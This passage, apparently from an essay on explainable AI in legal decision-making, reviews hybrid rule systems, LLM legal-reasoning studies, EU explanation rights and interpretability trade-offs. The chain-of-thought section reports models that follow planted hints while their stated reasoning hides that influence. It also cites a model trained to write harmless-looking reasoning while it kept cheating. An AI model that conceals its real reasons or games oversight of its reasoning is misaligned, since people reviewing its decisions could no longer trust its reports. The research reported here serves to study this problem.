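| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The published scores imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. With the tree, GPT-4o found about 67 of them and wrongly flagged about 14 lawful posts. Without the tree, it found nearly all of them but wrongly flagged about 150 lawful posts. The tree is a large improvement for a platform that removes posts automatically.

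The tree did not help every model in this way. GPT-5 mini found all the punishable posts without the tree, but only about 11 with it. A single "no" to a necessary condition clears a post, so a model that applies one condition too strictly misses most offences. Small factor errors add up in a similar way in other rule-based systems.

The comparison may also favour the tree, because the correct labels were produced in much the same way as Rulemapping's verdicts. Two lay annotators answered questions about the elements of the offence, and a formula turned their answers into a verdict. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, precision for the three best models fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 with the tree and was between 0.27 and 0.29 without it, though only nine of these posts were punishable.

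A legal researcher built the tree in about three hours, then spent four or five more refining it on some 50 other posts. By comparison, labelling for the Article 6 project took 216 hours. Von Cossel, who is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, reports that German courts, agencies and law firms have used the method for more than two decades, but in its purely symbolic form, without language models.

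### Hearsay, and what happened with newer models

*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) applied a similar design to hearsay. In American courts, hearsay is a statement made out of court that a party introduces to prove that the statement is true. Suppose a police officer asked Martin whether he had punched James, and Martin smiled and nodded. The nod is hearsay if a party uses it to prove that Martin punched James.

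The language model first picks out the statement, what it asserts and the issue in dispute. It then decides whether each condition holds, for example whether Martin made the statement out of court. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, applies the written rule. In one version, the language model also had to judge the opposites of some conditions, such as "in court" as well as "out of court", to reduce its bias toward answering "yes".

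With this version, OpenAI's o1 reached an F1 of 0.929 on 94 examples, making 6 errors. Without the rules, it scored 0.714 (20 errors) after seeing a few solved examples and 0.767 (17 errors) when told to reason step by step. Of the six models, only o1 and o3-mini clearly improved with the rules. (The published F1 of 0.867 for o3-mini doesn't match its precision and recall, which give 0.80.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with the rules, scoring at most 0.714, compared with 0.805 without them.

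*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) repeated the task with eleven mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the advantage mostly disappeared. The average F1 was 0.759 with the rules, 0.732 with solved examples and 0.764 with step-by-step reasoning. Adding the opposites, which had greatly helped o1, lowered the average with the rules to 0.732. The o1 result is therefore weak evidence of what another model would gain. On average, though, the rules did almost as well as step-by-step reasoning, and they let the user see which condition had decided each case.

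The 2026 study also included a medical task that didn't suit rules. The language model had to identify respiratory infections from symptoms and patient history, and rules based on diagnostic criteria scored 0.145, against 0.979 for solved examples. Sadowski and Chudziak explain that the same symptoms can fit several illnesses, so the criteria don't determine the diagnosis. Rules would have the same problem with a discretionary decision, such as how to divide property in a divorce, because they wouldn't specify how much weight to give each factor.

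### When the language model writes the rules

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate an insurance policy into Prolog. The simplest policy paid a cash benefit for hospital stays and was tested with nine claims. Seven models working alone got 78% to 88% right. Most wrongly refused the claim of an off-duty police officer bitten by his son, because the policy excluded injuries arising from police service.

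When the models translated both the policy and the claims into Prolog, their accuracy ranged from 41% to 89%, and most did worse than they had alone. Kant and colleagues then gave the models a description of the facts that every claim would contain. Three models appear in all three tests, with o1 represented by its preview version in the first two:

| Language model | Alone | Prolog without guidance | Prolog with guidance |
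|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| o1 | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |

A fourth model, o3-mini, also scored 100% with guidance. But the last column measures an easier task, because the researchers supplied the claims already translated into Prolog in the guided test. The model didn't have to work out the facts itself. The figures show that a language model can write correct rules for a short policy, but not that the whole system would outperform the model alone.

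On two longer sections about fertility treatment from a real student health plan, o1's rules were right for 95% and 87% of test claims. The other models' rules were right for between 37% and 72%. The study doesn't report how any model did on these sections without Prolog. In one attempt, GPT-4o left out a requirement that women aged 39 or over have had a hormone test within the last six months. Those rules would wrongly accept every older test, and each trace would look complete.

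Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, had the language model o1 write one set of rules for calculating US federal tax, which other models then applied to 96 cases. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the correct amount. Models without built-in reasoning averaged 76.4% with the rules and 18.8% without them. But they reached 58.3% by writing a short program for each case instead, so a large part of the gain came from having a computer do the arithmetic.

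The two reasoning models did worse with the rules than alone, with o4-mini falling from 91.7% to 87.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 82.3% to 77.1%. The test also avoids much of the difficulty of real statutes because its nine sections of the tax code had been edited to remove ambiguity, according to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025).

The best results come from commercial contracts, where most terms are numbers, dates and thresholds. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) describe their company's system in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*. A language model translates each contract once into a fixed graph of rules. When an invoice or a shipment arrives, a smaller model chooses the relevant clause and passes the facts to the rules. The system judged 99.5% of 400 simulated events from four contracts correctly. Frontier models that read the whole contract each time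 scored between 58.0% and 82.8%.

The gap was widest for a transport contract with 76 possible branches and price brackets, where the system scored 98% and the other models between 22% and 46%. Those models rarely got the arithmetic wrong. More often, they applied the right formula to the wrong value, such as the rate for a different weight class. Sójka and Kowalczyk report that the system has handled live billing for more than a year, at about 1,000 events a month. These are a vendor's own figures, but they show how well the design can work on a task with little open texture, where the contract settles nearly every question.

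### Errors the rules catch and errors that pass through

Written rules prevent a language model from contradicting its own findings. On a task about who could join a clinical trial, in the 2026 study by Sadowski and Chudziak, the average F1 was 0.744 when the rule turned the model's findings into a verdict, but 0.545 when the model made the same kind of findings and then gave the verdict itself. The second score was also lower than the 0.708 the model averaged with solved examples and no separate findings.

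Rules also limit the model to the relevant questions. In the hate-speech test, most language models working alone flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes only because the post mentioned it, although a different subsection covers that offence. The tree contained no question about it. Rules also ensure that the program considers every condition and calculates the dates correctly, as they did for the 2005 transaction.

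The written rules can't correct a language model's wrong answer. Both of the errors that Sójka and Kowalczyk found were of this kind. The smaller model once chose the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts. Such errors matter more when a single question covers more of the decision. The clinical-trial rule is an extreme case because its main condition, whether the statement followed from the trial's criteria, was the whole question. Its trace would give the language model's answer as the reason the statement follows.

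A fact can also be lost because the rules have no term for it. The tax rules had no term for itemised deductions, so when a case mentioned four, the model recorded only the taxpayer's income and marital status, and the program overestimated the tax. Every step in the trace was correct, so only someone who reread the original facts would notice the omission.

When the language model writes the rules, it can also get their logic wrong. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the insurance policy's exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so they applied only if a claimant was both over 80 and injured while, say, working as a firefighter. A lawyer can find such a mistake by reading the rules once, which is easier than checking every decision, but the lawyer must know how to read Prolog.

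*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) found that language models also add premises. Five models had to decide whether a clause in a real confidentiality agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. When they translated the text into logic for a solver, they sometimes included obligations that the clause didn't contain, and the solver then reasoned correctly from these invented obligations. Compared with the models answering alone, using the solver improved accuracy only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 63.1% to 74.5%. Accuracy for the other four fell by between 6 and 23 percentage points.

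The researchers also told the models to run the logic themselves and report the outcome. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the reported answer differed from what the solver gave when the researchers ran the code. The 52.5% includes code that could not run, and without it that model's rate was 28.6%. These mismatched reports look like traces but don't record a calculation. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary software run the rules, as Machina Pauliana and Rulemapping do.

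The solver draws only conclusions that follow from its inputs, which can be useful. One clause let the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The models were asked whether this limited the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement. Many lawyers would probably say yes, but they would be assuming that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle such a question, so that a lawyer can accept or reject them. The British Nationality Act program similarly attached its assumptions to its answer.

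## Whether a separate justification explains the decision

Mistral's explanation of the 2005 transaction relied on a presumption that the rules had correctly rejected. Nobody intended that mismatch, but Split Up's designers deliberately separated reasons from conclusions. They defended this partly by comparing the program with judges, who may also decide first and find their reasons afterwards. The objection is that such an explanation can be legally sound without showing how the program reached its answer.

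### The defence of separate reasons

The American legal realists made the claim about judges in the 1920s and 1930s. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that in a difficult case he studied the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. The reasoning came later, when he wrote the opinion. Few lawyers accept the extreme version of the claim, that legal rules make no difference to the outcome. Zeleznikow cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who called that view one of the two great vices of legal theory. The other was the belief that rules dictate results as a computer program does. The defence of Split Up relies only on the modest claim that judges often can't trace how they reached a decision.

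A distinction from the philosophy of science seems to make it harmless to justify a decision separately from how it was reached. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how somebody comes upon an idea, from the context of justification, which is how they support it. The chemist August Kekulé said he had found the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire and picturing a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure anyway, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on the dream. Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to judges in 1961. A judge's hunch belongs to discovery, and an appeal court normally examines the reasons in the judgment without asking what went through the judge's mind.

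Reasons are also more useful than a record of the process because Helen's lawyer can check them and appeal against them, which she can't do with a hunch or a printout of 336 weights.

Split Up's designers built this view into their later templates. Stranieri and colleagues give the example of a refugee who must show a well-founded fear of persecution. The template lists three ways to get from the facts to the conclusion: an immigration expert's rules, a neural network trained on past cases, and "human", which lets a person reach the conclusion however they like. The reasons the facts are relevant are the same for all three. Anyone who accepts a tribunal member's conclusion on these terms needs a reason to hold the network to a stricter standard.

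### How well people report their own reasons

Psychological research supports the premise that people often can't report what influenced their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers suggested it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

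In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name the brand Tide. They explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in these situations infer the cause of their choice from a shared theory of what usually causes such choices, rather than observing it. Their report is right when the theory happens to fit. Outsiders who only read about some of the experiments guessed much the same causes as the participants had reported, as you would expect if the participants were guessing too.

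Choosing stockings is very different from writing a judgment, and critics argued that people may report more accurately on decisions they deliberate over. But there is some evidence about judges too. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave federal judges the simulated war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-4o. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant, but Spamann and Klöhn reported that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

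This makes the comparison with judges accurate but less comforting. The judges' reasons concealed a ground that no court may rely on, and a program that imitates this practice has the same fault. Aikenhead mentions critical legal scholars who hold that published reasons leave out part of what decides cases. If they are right, a network that gives weight to an unexpected factor may have picked up something true about the courts. If the template lists only respectable factors, the people who could act on that finding would not see it.

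### Where the comparison with judges fails

Writing out the reasons for a decision can change it. A judge who starts with a hunch sometimes changes her mind when she finds that the opinion "won't write" because the precedents go against the result or the facts don't support it. Aikenhead observes that even a judge who decides a case in a novel way must fit the decision into the rest of the law and justify any distinction from earlier cases. Split Up has no such check, because its template fits every percentage the network can produce.

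A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a network relies on an improper ground in 10% of its decisions, so the odds of an improper ground are 1 to 9. Reading the justification changes those odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(justification appears | improper ground) / P(justification appears | proper ground)

A fixed template appears every time, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds remain 1 to 9. Suppose a judge can always write convincing reasons when the true ground was proper, but only half the time when it was improper. The ratio is then 0.5, the odds fall to 1 to 18, and the chance of an improper ground falls from 10% to about 5.3%. By this measure, requiring a judge to give convincing reasons screens out some improper decisions, which the template cannot do.

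The benzene example is also a poor analogy for discretionary decisions. The evidence favours the ring over the alternatives, so it doesn't matter that Kekulé got the idea from a dream. But where the law permits a range of figures, as in Mark and Helen's case, something other than the stated reasons determines which figure is chosen. Only an account of the process can show whether that was a proper consideration or an accident of training. By contrast, when a pension claim depends only on age, the cited rule determines the answer, and anyone can check it without knowing what the program did.

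Courts also consider more than the stated reasons for a decision. A judge who owns shares in a company that is a party to the case must step aside, however good her judgment would have been. An employer who says he dismissed a pregnant woman for poor timekeeping can lose if the tribunal finds that her pregnancy was the real reason, even if she was often late.

Aikenhead writes that the essential purpose of explanation and justification is to convince the user that the result is correct. Whether the user is convinced is a poor test of a template, because citing section 79(4) can convince the user of a wrong percentage as easily as a right one.

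### Putting a hint in the question

Researchers can study this dispute experimentally with language models. Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps could be a justification that the model would have written anyway, although readers naturally take them for the process that produced the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. It need not describe every internal calculation. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended at 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an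 intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Most tests don't require access to the inside of the model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a common method on 498 multiple-choice exam questions:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in law believes the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the one in the hint.
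4. Check whether the written reasoning admits the influence.

Young tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% and no clear relation to size. In the other 3,115 cases, the reasoning left out or played down the hint's influence.

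Young also used a second method of scoring. It searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an admission, and sent the remaining cases to three other language models:

| What the hint claimed | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
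| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key contains this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most for the professor, probably because models often mention the professor's opinion and then present their own argument, as if the opinion had merely confirmed it. A phrase search counts this as an admission, but a judge looking for dependence may not. Legal reasoning can be ambiguous in the same way, since a court can mention a fact without revealing that it was decisive.

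No single percentage describes how faithful a model is. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by James Chua and Owain Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, when a hint influenced its answer, mentioned the hint 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning, did so 7% of the time, so such training seems to help. Young used different hints and a different scoring method, and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

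The tests can mislead in both directions. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that counting mentions of a hint can make models look less faithful than they are. A model that always mentions the hint may still leave out influences that the testers did not plant. Barez and colleagues also report that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an approximate sum with other addition steps. When asked for its method, it gave the usual explanation for such an answer, as the shoppers had, and described carrying digits the way children learn to at school.

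### What the claimant gets to read

A claimant would probably see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the answers for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Only about a third of the final answers mentioned the hint. GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with hint words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers.

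These figures may exaggerate the gap, because the search words included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which long reasoning could contain by chance. Still, an office that keeps the reasoning is more likely to find an improper influence than one that keeps only the letter to the claimant. That advantage could disappear if developers trained models to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained this way learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

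Researchers often treat the reasoning as reliable anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, and 217 were classified as having central claims that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

### Changing the law or a decisive fact

Hints in exam questions are a rough stand-in for improper grounds in a legal decision. Sadhu, Arora and Seth's experiments with swapped authorities come closer, though the same verdict can be right under both the original authority and its replacement. Sadhu and colleagues therefore isolated questions about confidentiality agreements for which replacing one obligation with another reversed the correct answer. A model that followed the named obligation would have changed its answer every time. The six models they tested changed their answers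 in 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases.

Only 12 cases met this condition, and each model changed its answer in six to eight of them. A model may sometimes have misread the contract, and some of the changes may have been accidental. In the human rights cases, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Even so, the models had to name the obligation they relied on, and in a third to a half of the 12 contract cases the answer stayed the same when that obligation changed.

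*JPO* (2026) addresses the risk that a model trained to predict criminal judgments will learn to copy rationalisations. The developers had another model write the reasons used in training, and that model could already see the actual judgment. To test the trained model, lawyers changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The developers then counted how often the predicted charge, sentence or article of law changed in the expected direction. Stricter instructions for writing the reasons made the trained model respond correctly to these edits markedly more often.

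*JPO* presents this as evidence that the prediction depends on the reasoning. It is good evidence that the prediction depends on the right facts, which matters more to the defendant than polished prose. But a network that gave only the length of a prison sentence, with no reasons, could pass the same test. To show that the prediction depends on the reasoning, the developers would have to alter the reasoning while leaving the case unchanged, and see whether the prediction changed.

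### What European law requires

European data protection law gives some people a right to an account of the process. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked.

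Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received showed a very good credit rating, although she had actually been assessed as unable to afford the €10. Split Up's warrant about equal contributions could mislead Helen in a similar way.

On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" well enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how, and to challenge the decision. Neither a copy of the algorithm nor a description of every step is enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. If the company considers part of the information a trade secret, it must give that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

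The word "actually" makes it hard to rely on a justification composed separately from the decision, however sound. The rest of the ruling excludes a printout of the weights, so an explanation has to be both faithful and readable. It can still be fairly modest. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. An office can find this out by rerunning the network with one fact changed, without understanding how the network works. This comparison wouldn't be a legal reason, so a public authority that must also justify its decisions in law would need to give a legal reason as well.

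This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, and covers fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the Court extended this category to credit scores on which another company relies heavily. The right would probably not cover a decision by a judge who merely consulted Split Up.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and assistance to courts. Someone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

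Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that Article 86 covers. Whether a claimant can use the new right therefore depends on when those rules start to apply, as well as on the date for Article 86. The right under the data protection regulation doesn't depend on these dates.

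### The hybrid designs against that standard

The ruling gives a practical test for the hybrid designs, which is whether the office can describe what the program actually did in terms the claimant can understand and challenge.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Rules extracted from a network | They fail whenever they disagree with the network, and even a matching answer may have a different basis. |
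| Networks built from written rules | Printing the original rules would be misleading, because training may have changed them. |
| Rules for a single case, as in MACIE | They pass if they are short enough to follow, because they state conditions that were enough for the network's answer. |
| Split Up | It passes for the chain of smaller conclusions, but its fixed warrants don't describe how the networks reached them. |
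| Learned factors with written rules | The trace passes from the factors onwards, but it doesn't show why the network found a factor. |
| Language-model inputs with written rules | The trace again passes from the inputs onwards, but the model's reasons for an input need separate testing. |
| Rules written by a language model | The trace passes if ordinary software runs the rules, even where they misstate the law. |

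With most of these designs, the office could supply part of what is missing by changing facts and rerunning the learned step. In the late-claim system, the program could remove the sentence about the sister's phone call and check whether the score for "office knew about the admission" fell below 0.5. If it did, the office could tell the claimant in its letter that this sentence had made the difference, and an official with the phone log could check whether the call took place.

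## What explainability costs in accuracy and what it gains

A system can satisfy the European Court's test and still be a poor choice if it refuses many valid claims that a network would have accepted. People who believe that explainability reduces accuracy expect this wherever the decision is complicated. Part of their argument is mathematically certain, but that part applies only to the old cases.

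### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

Suppose one developer considers only readable models, a set *G*, while another considers a wider set *H* that includes all of them. The second developer's best model fits the training cases at least as well:

lowest training error in *H* ≤ lowest training error in *G*

A developer who can choose any model can fit past cases at least as well as one limited to readable models, because the readable models are among the choices. The model chosen may still do worse on new cases, because a wider choice also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the past ones.

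For example, a file might record four yes-or-no facts about each late claim: whether the claimant was in hospital, whether the office's letter arrived, and two facts that make no difference. The 16 combinations are equally common. Hospital patients win 80% of the time and everyone else wins 20%. A short rule gives each of these two groups the answer that was most common for it in the file. A full table stores a separate answer for each combination, so it can reproduce the short rule or any other rule based on these facts.

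With one training case per combination, the table fits all 16 outcomes perfectly. But any case, old or new, has the usual outcome only 80% of the time, so the table is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of new cases. The short rule fits only about 80% of the old cases, but it bases each answer on eight of them. It therefore gives the usual outcome 96.7% of the time (tossing a coin for ties) and is right in 78% of new cases.

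The result changes if the letter matters too. In the lower half of this table, hospital patients usually win only if they received no letter, which the short rule can't express:

| Who wins 80% of the time | Training cases | Short rule, new cases | Full table, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 16 | 78.0% | 68.0% |
| Hospital patients | 144 | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| Hospital patients who got no letter | 16 | 64.0% | 68.0% |
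| Hospital patients who got no letter | 144 | 65.0% | 78.8% |

Adding cases makes the full table accurate but barely improves a short rule that leaves out a relevant fact. Whether a readable model is less accurate therefore depends on how many cases there are and how much the model omits, and a developer usually knows only the number of cases.

### The asthma rule

The best-known test of the trade-off comes from a 1990s American project to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They then counted the deaths among the patients each model rated most likely to survive.

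The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, whether the models picked the safest 10% of patients or the safest 60%. For the safest 30%, about 1,300 people, every model had an error rate below 1.5%. The models differed far more in size, from 6 to 46 variables and from 10 to over 600 numerical parameters.

This looks like strong evidence against a trade-off, but one percentage point of 1,300 patients is 13 deaths. The test was also too small to separate the models. Cooper and colleagues calculated that confirming the differences they saw between logistic regression and the other methods would take between 27,419 and about 2.6 million patients. (Logistic regression is the single-unit network from the late-claim example, with one weight for each fact.)

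Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a larger gap in AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss would score 0.5. On one pneumonia dataset, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the networks led by about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression over the networks.

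The reason was a rule that a different program had learned from the same kind of data: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project concluded that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a program had used the pattern to send asthmatics home, it would have denied them the intensive care that lowered their risk.

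The networks had almost certainly learned the same asthma pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see the weight in that model and change it.

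Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model. This replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve, so that risk can rise slowly with age up to 60 and quickly after that. The version they preferred, GA2M, also includes some pairs of facts:

score = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) + …

A doctor can look at each curve separately, and each pair as a coloured map. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 pairs. The researchers also built one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

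| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

GA2M beat both unreadable models on pneumonia and matched the better of them on readmission, while logistic regression came last on both tasks. The table doesn't include the old neural networks, but if they beat logistic regression by 0.02, they would score about 0.86, roughly the same as GA2M.

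The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but they would have had to investigate before removing either curve. People can see what a readable model has learned, but someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise that it is wrong, which was easy with asthma because every doctor knows it is dangerous.

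The episode also raises a problem with using test accuracy to measure what a model loses by being explainable. The test patients with asthma had received intensive care too, so correcting the curve would probably lower the model's score while making it safer. Caruana (2022) points out in slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under the usual care. A doctor deciding who should get that care needs the corrected model.

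### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is limited to structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous convictions. Rudin argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data once somebody has prepared the columns carefully. Where a simple model loses no real accuracy, it makes little sense to build a black box and then explain it with a second model whose predictions sometimes differ.

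Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a learned list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

1. a man aged 18 to 20,
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
3. anyone with more than three previous offences.

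The short list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. A form with three entries has a 3% chance.

But COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks because, by Rudin's account, experts designed it without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if the company published it. A credit-scoring contest in 2018 is a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model that needed no separate explanation won one of the prizes. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

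Rudin adds that a readable model can end up more accurate, because people who understand it can find mistakes in the data. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of method changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

Finding a short list of rules is a hard computing problem. The method behind the three rules searches for the list that minimises

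share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ sets how much accuracy the program will give up for a more readable list. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. A legal condition can easily fall below that threshold. In the Dutch tort experiment, only four or five of the 500 training cases failed on imputability alone. At this setting the program would probably leave that condition out, much as the networks did, but a lawyer reading the list would see that it was missing.

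### Many equally accurate models

To explain why accurate readable models should exist at all, Rudin appeals to what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

*R* = {*f* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε}

A limited file of cases can't distinguish between these models. With 500 test cases, for example, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so many models that differ by a point or two are effectively tied. Rudin argues that a large and varied set of tied models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a conjecture, and it is a reason to look for a readable model but doesn't prove that one exists. In the last row of the late-claim table, no short rule comes within 13 points of the full table.

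The same argument creates a difficulty for explanations, because equally accurate models may yield different explanations, like the four rules that fitted the same two late claims. Muñoz Soro and Serrano-Cinca (2021), in *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody*, trained two kinds of neural network on the same Spanish custody appeals. The networks were 86.4% and 84.6% accurate, and both gave most weight to the parents' relationship. But the appealing parent's sex was 25% as important as that factor in one network and 63% as important in the other. A father who asked how much his sex had counted would get a different answer depending on which network the court used.

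A readable model would give him a faithful explanation of how it reached its prediction, but the explanation would not show that the judges reasoned the same way, or that another equally accurate model would have made the same prediction for him.

### A network and a tree on 1,884 custody rulings

The Spanish study is also one of the few direct comparisons on legal decisions. Its 1,884 rulings date from 2016 to 2020 and concern appeals over joint or sole custody. Two law graduates read each ruling and counted the phrases that favoured either arrangement under eight headings, such as the child's wishes, the parents' relationship and their working hours. Muñoz Soro and Serrano-Cinca trained their models on the older half of the rulings and tested them on the newer half:

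| Model | What it predicted | Accuracy | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Joint or sole custody | 83.3% | 60.2% |
| Better neural network | Joint or sole custody | 86.4% | 60.2% |
| Decision tree | Whether the appeal succeeded | 90.7% | 81.7% |

The tree scored 90.7% on an easier target than the network's, since more than four appeals in five fail, so its score does not show that readable models are more accurate. It made about half as many errors as always predicting failure would, while the network made about a third as many as always predicting sole custody would. The fair comparison is between the network and logistic regression, which had the same inputs and target. The network was right in 29 more of the 942 rulings, a gain of about three percentage points.

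Three points of accuracy could matter to the parents in those 29 cases, but the readable model revealed a pattern that a lawyer would want to know about. Its weights imply that, other things being equal, the odds of ending in joint custody were about a quarter as high for a father's appeal as for a mother's. This needn't mean that the judges were biased. Most fathers were appealing for joint custody and most mothers for sole custody, so a father's appeal usually meant that the first court had ordered sole custody, and appeal courts usually upheld the first decision. The parent's sex was probably a proxy for that decision, much as asthma was a proxy for intensive care.

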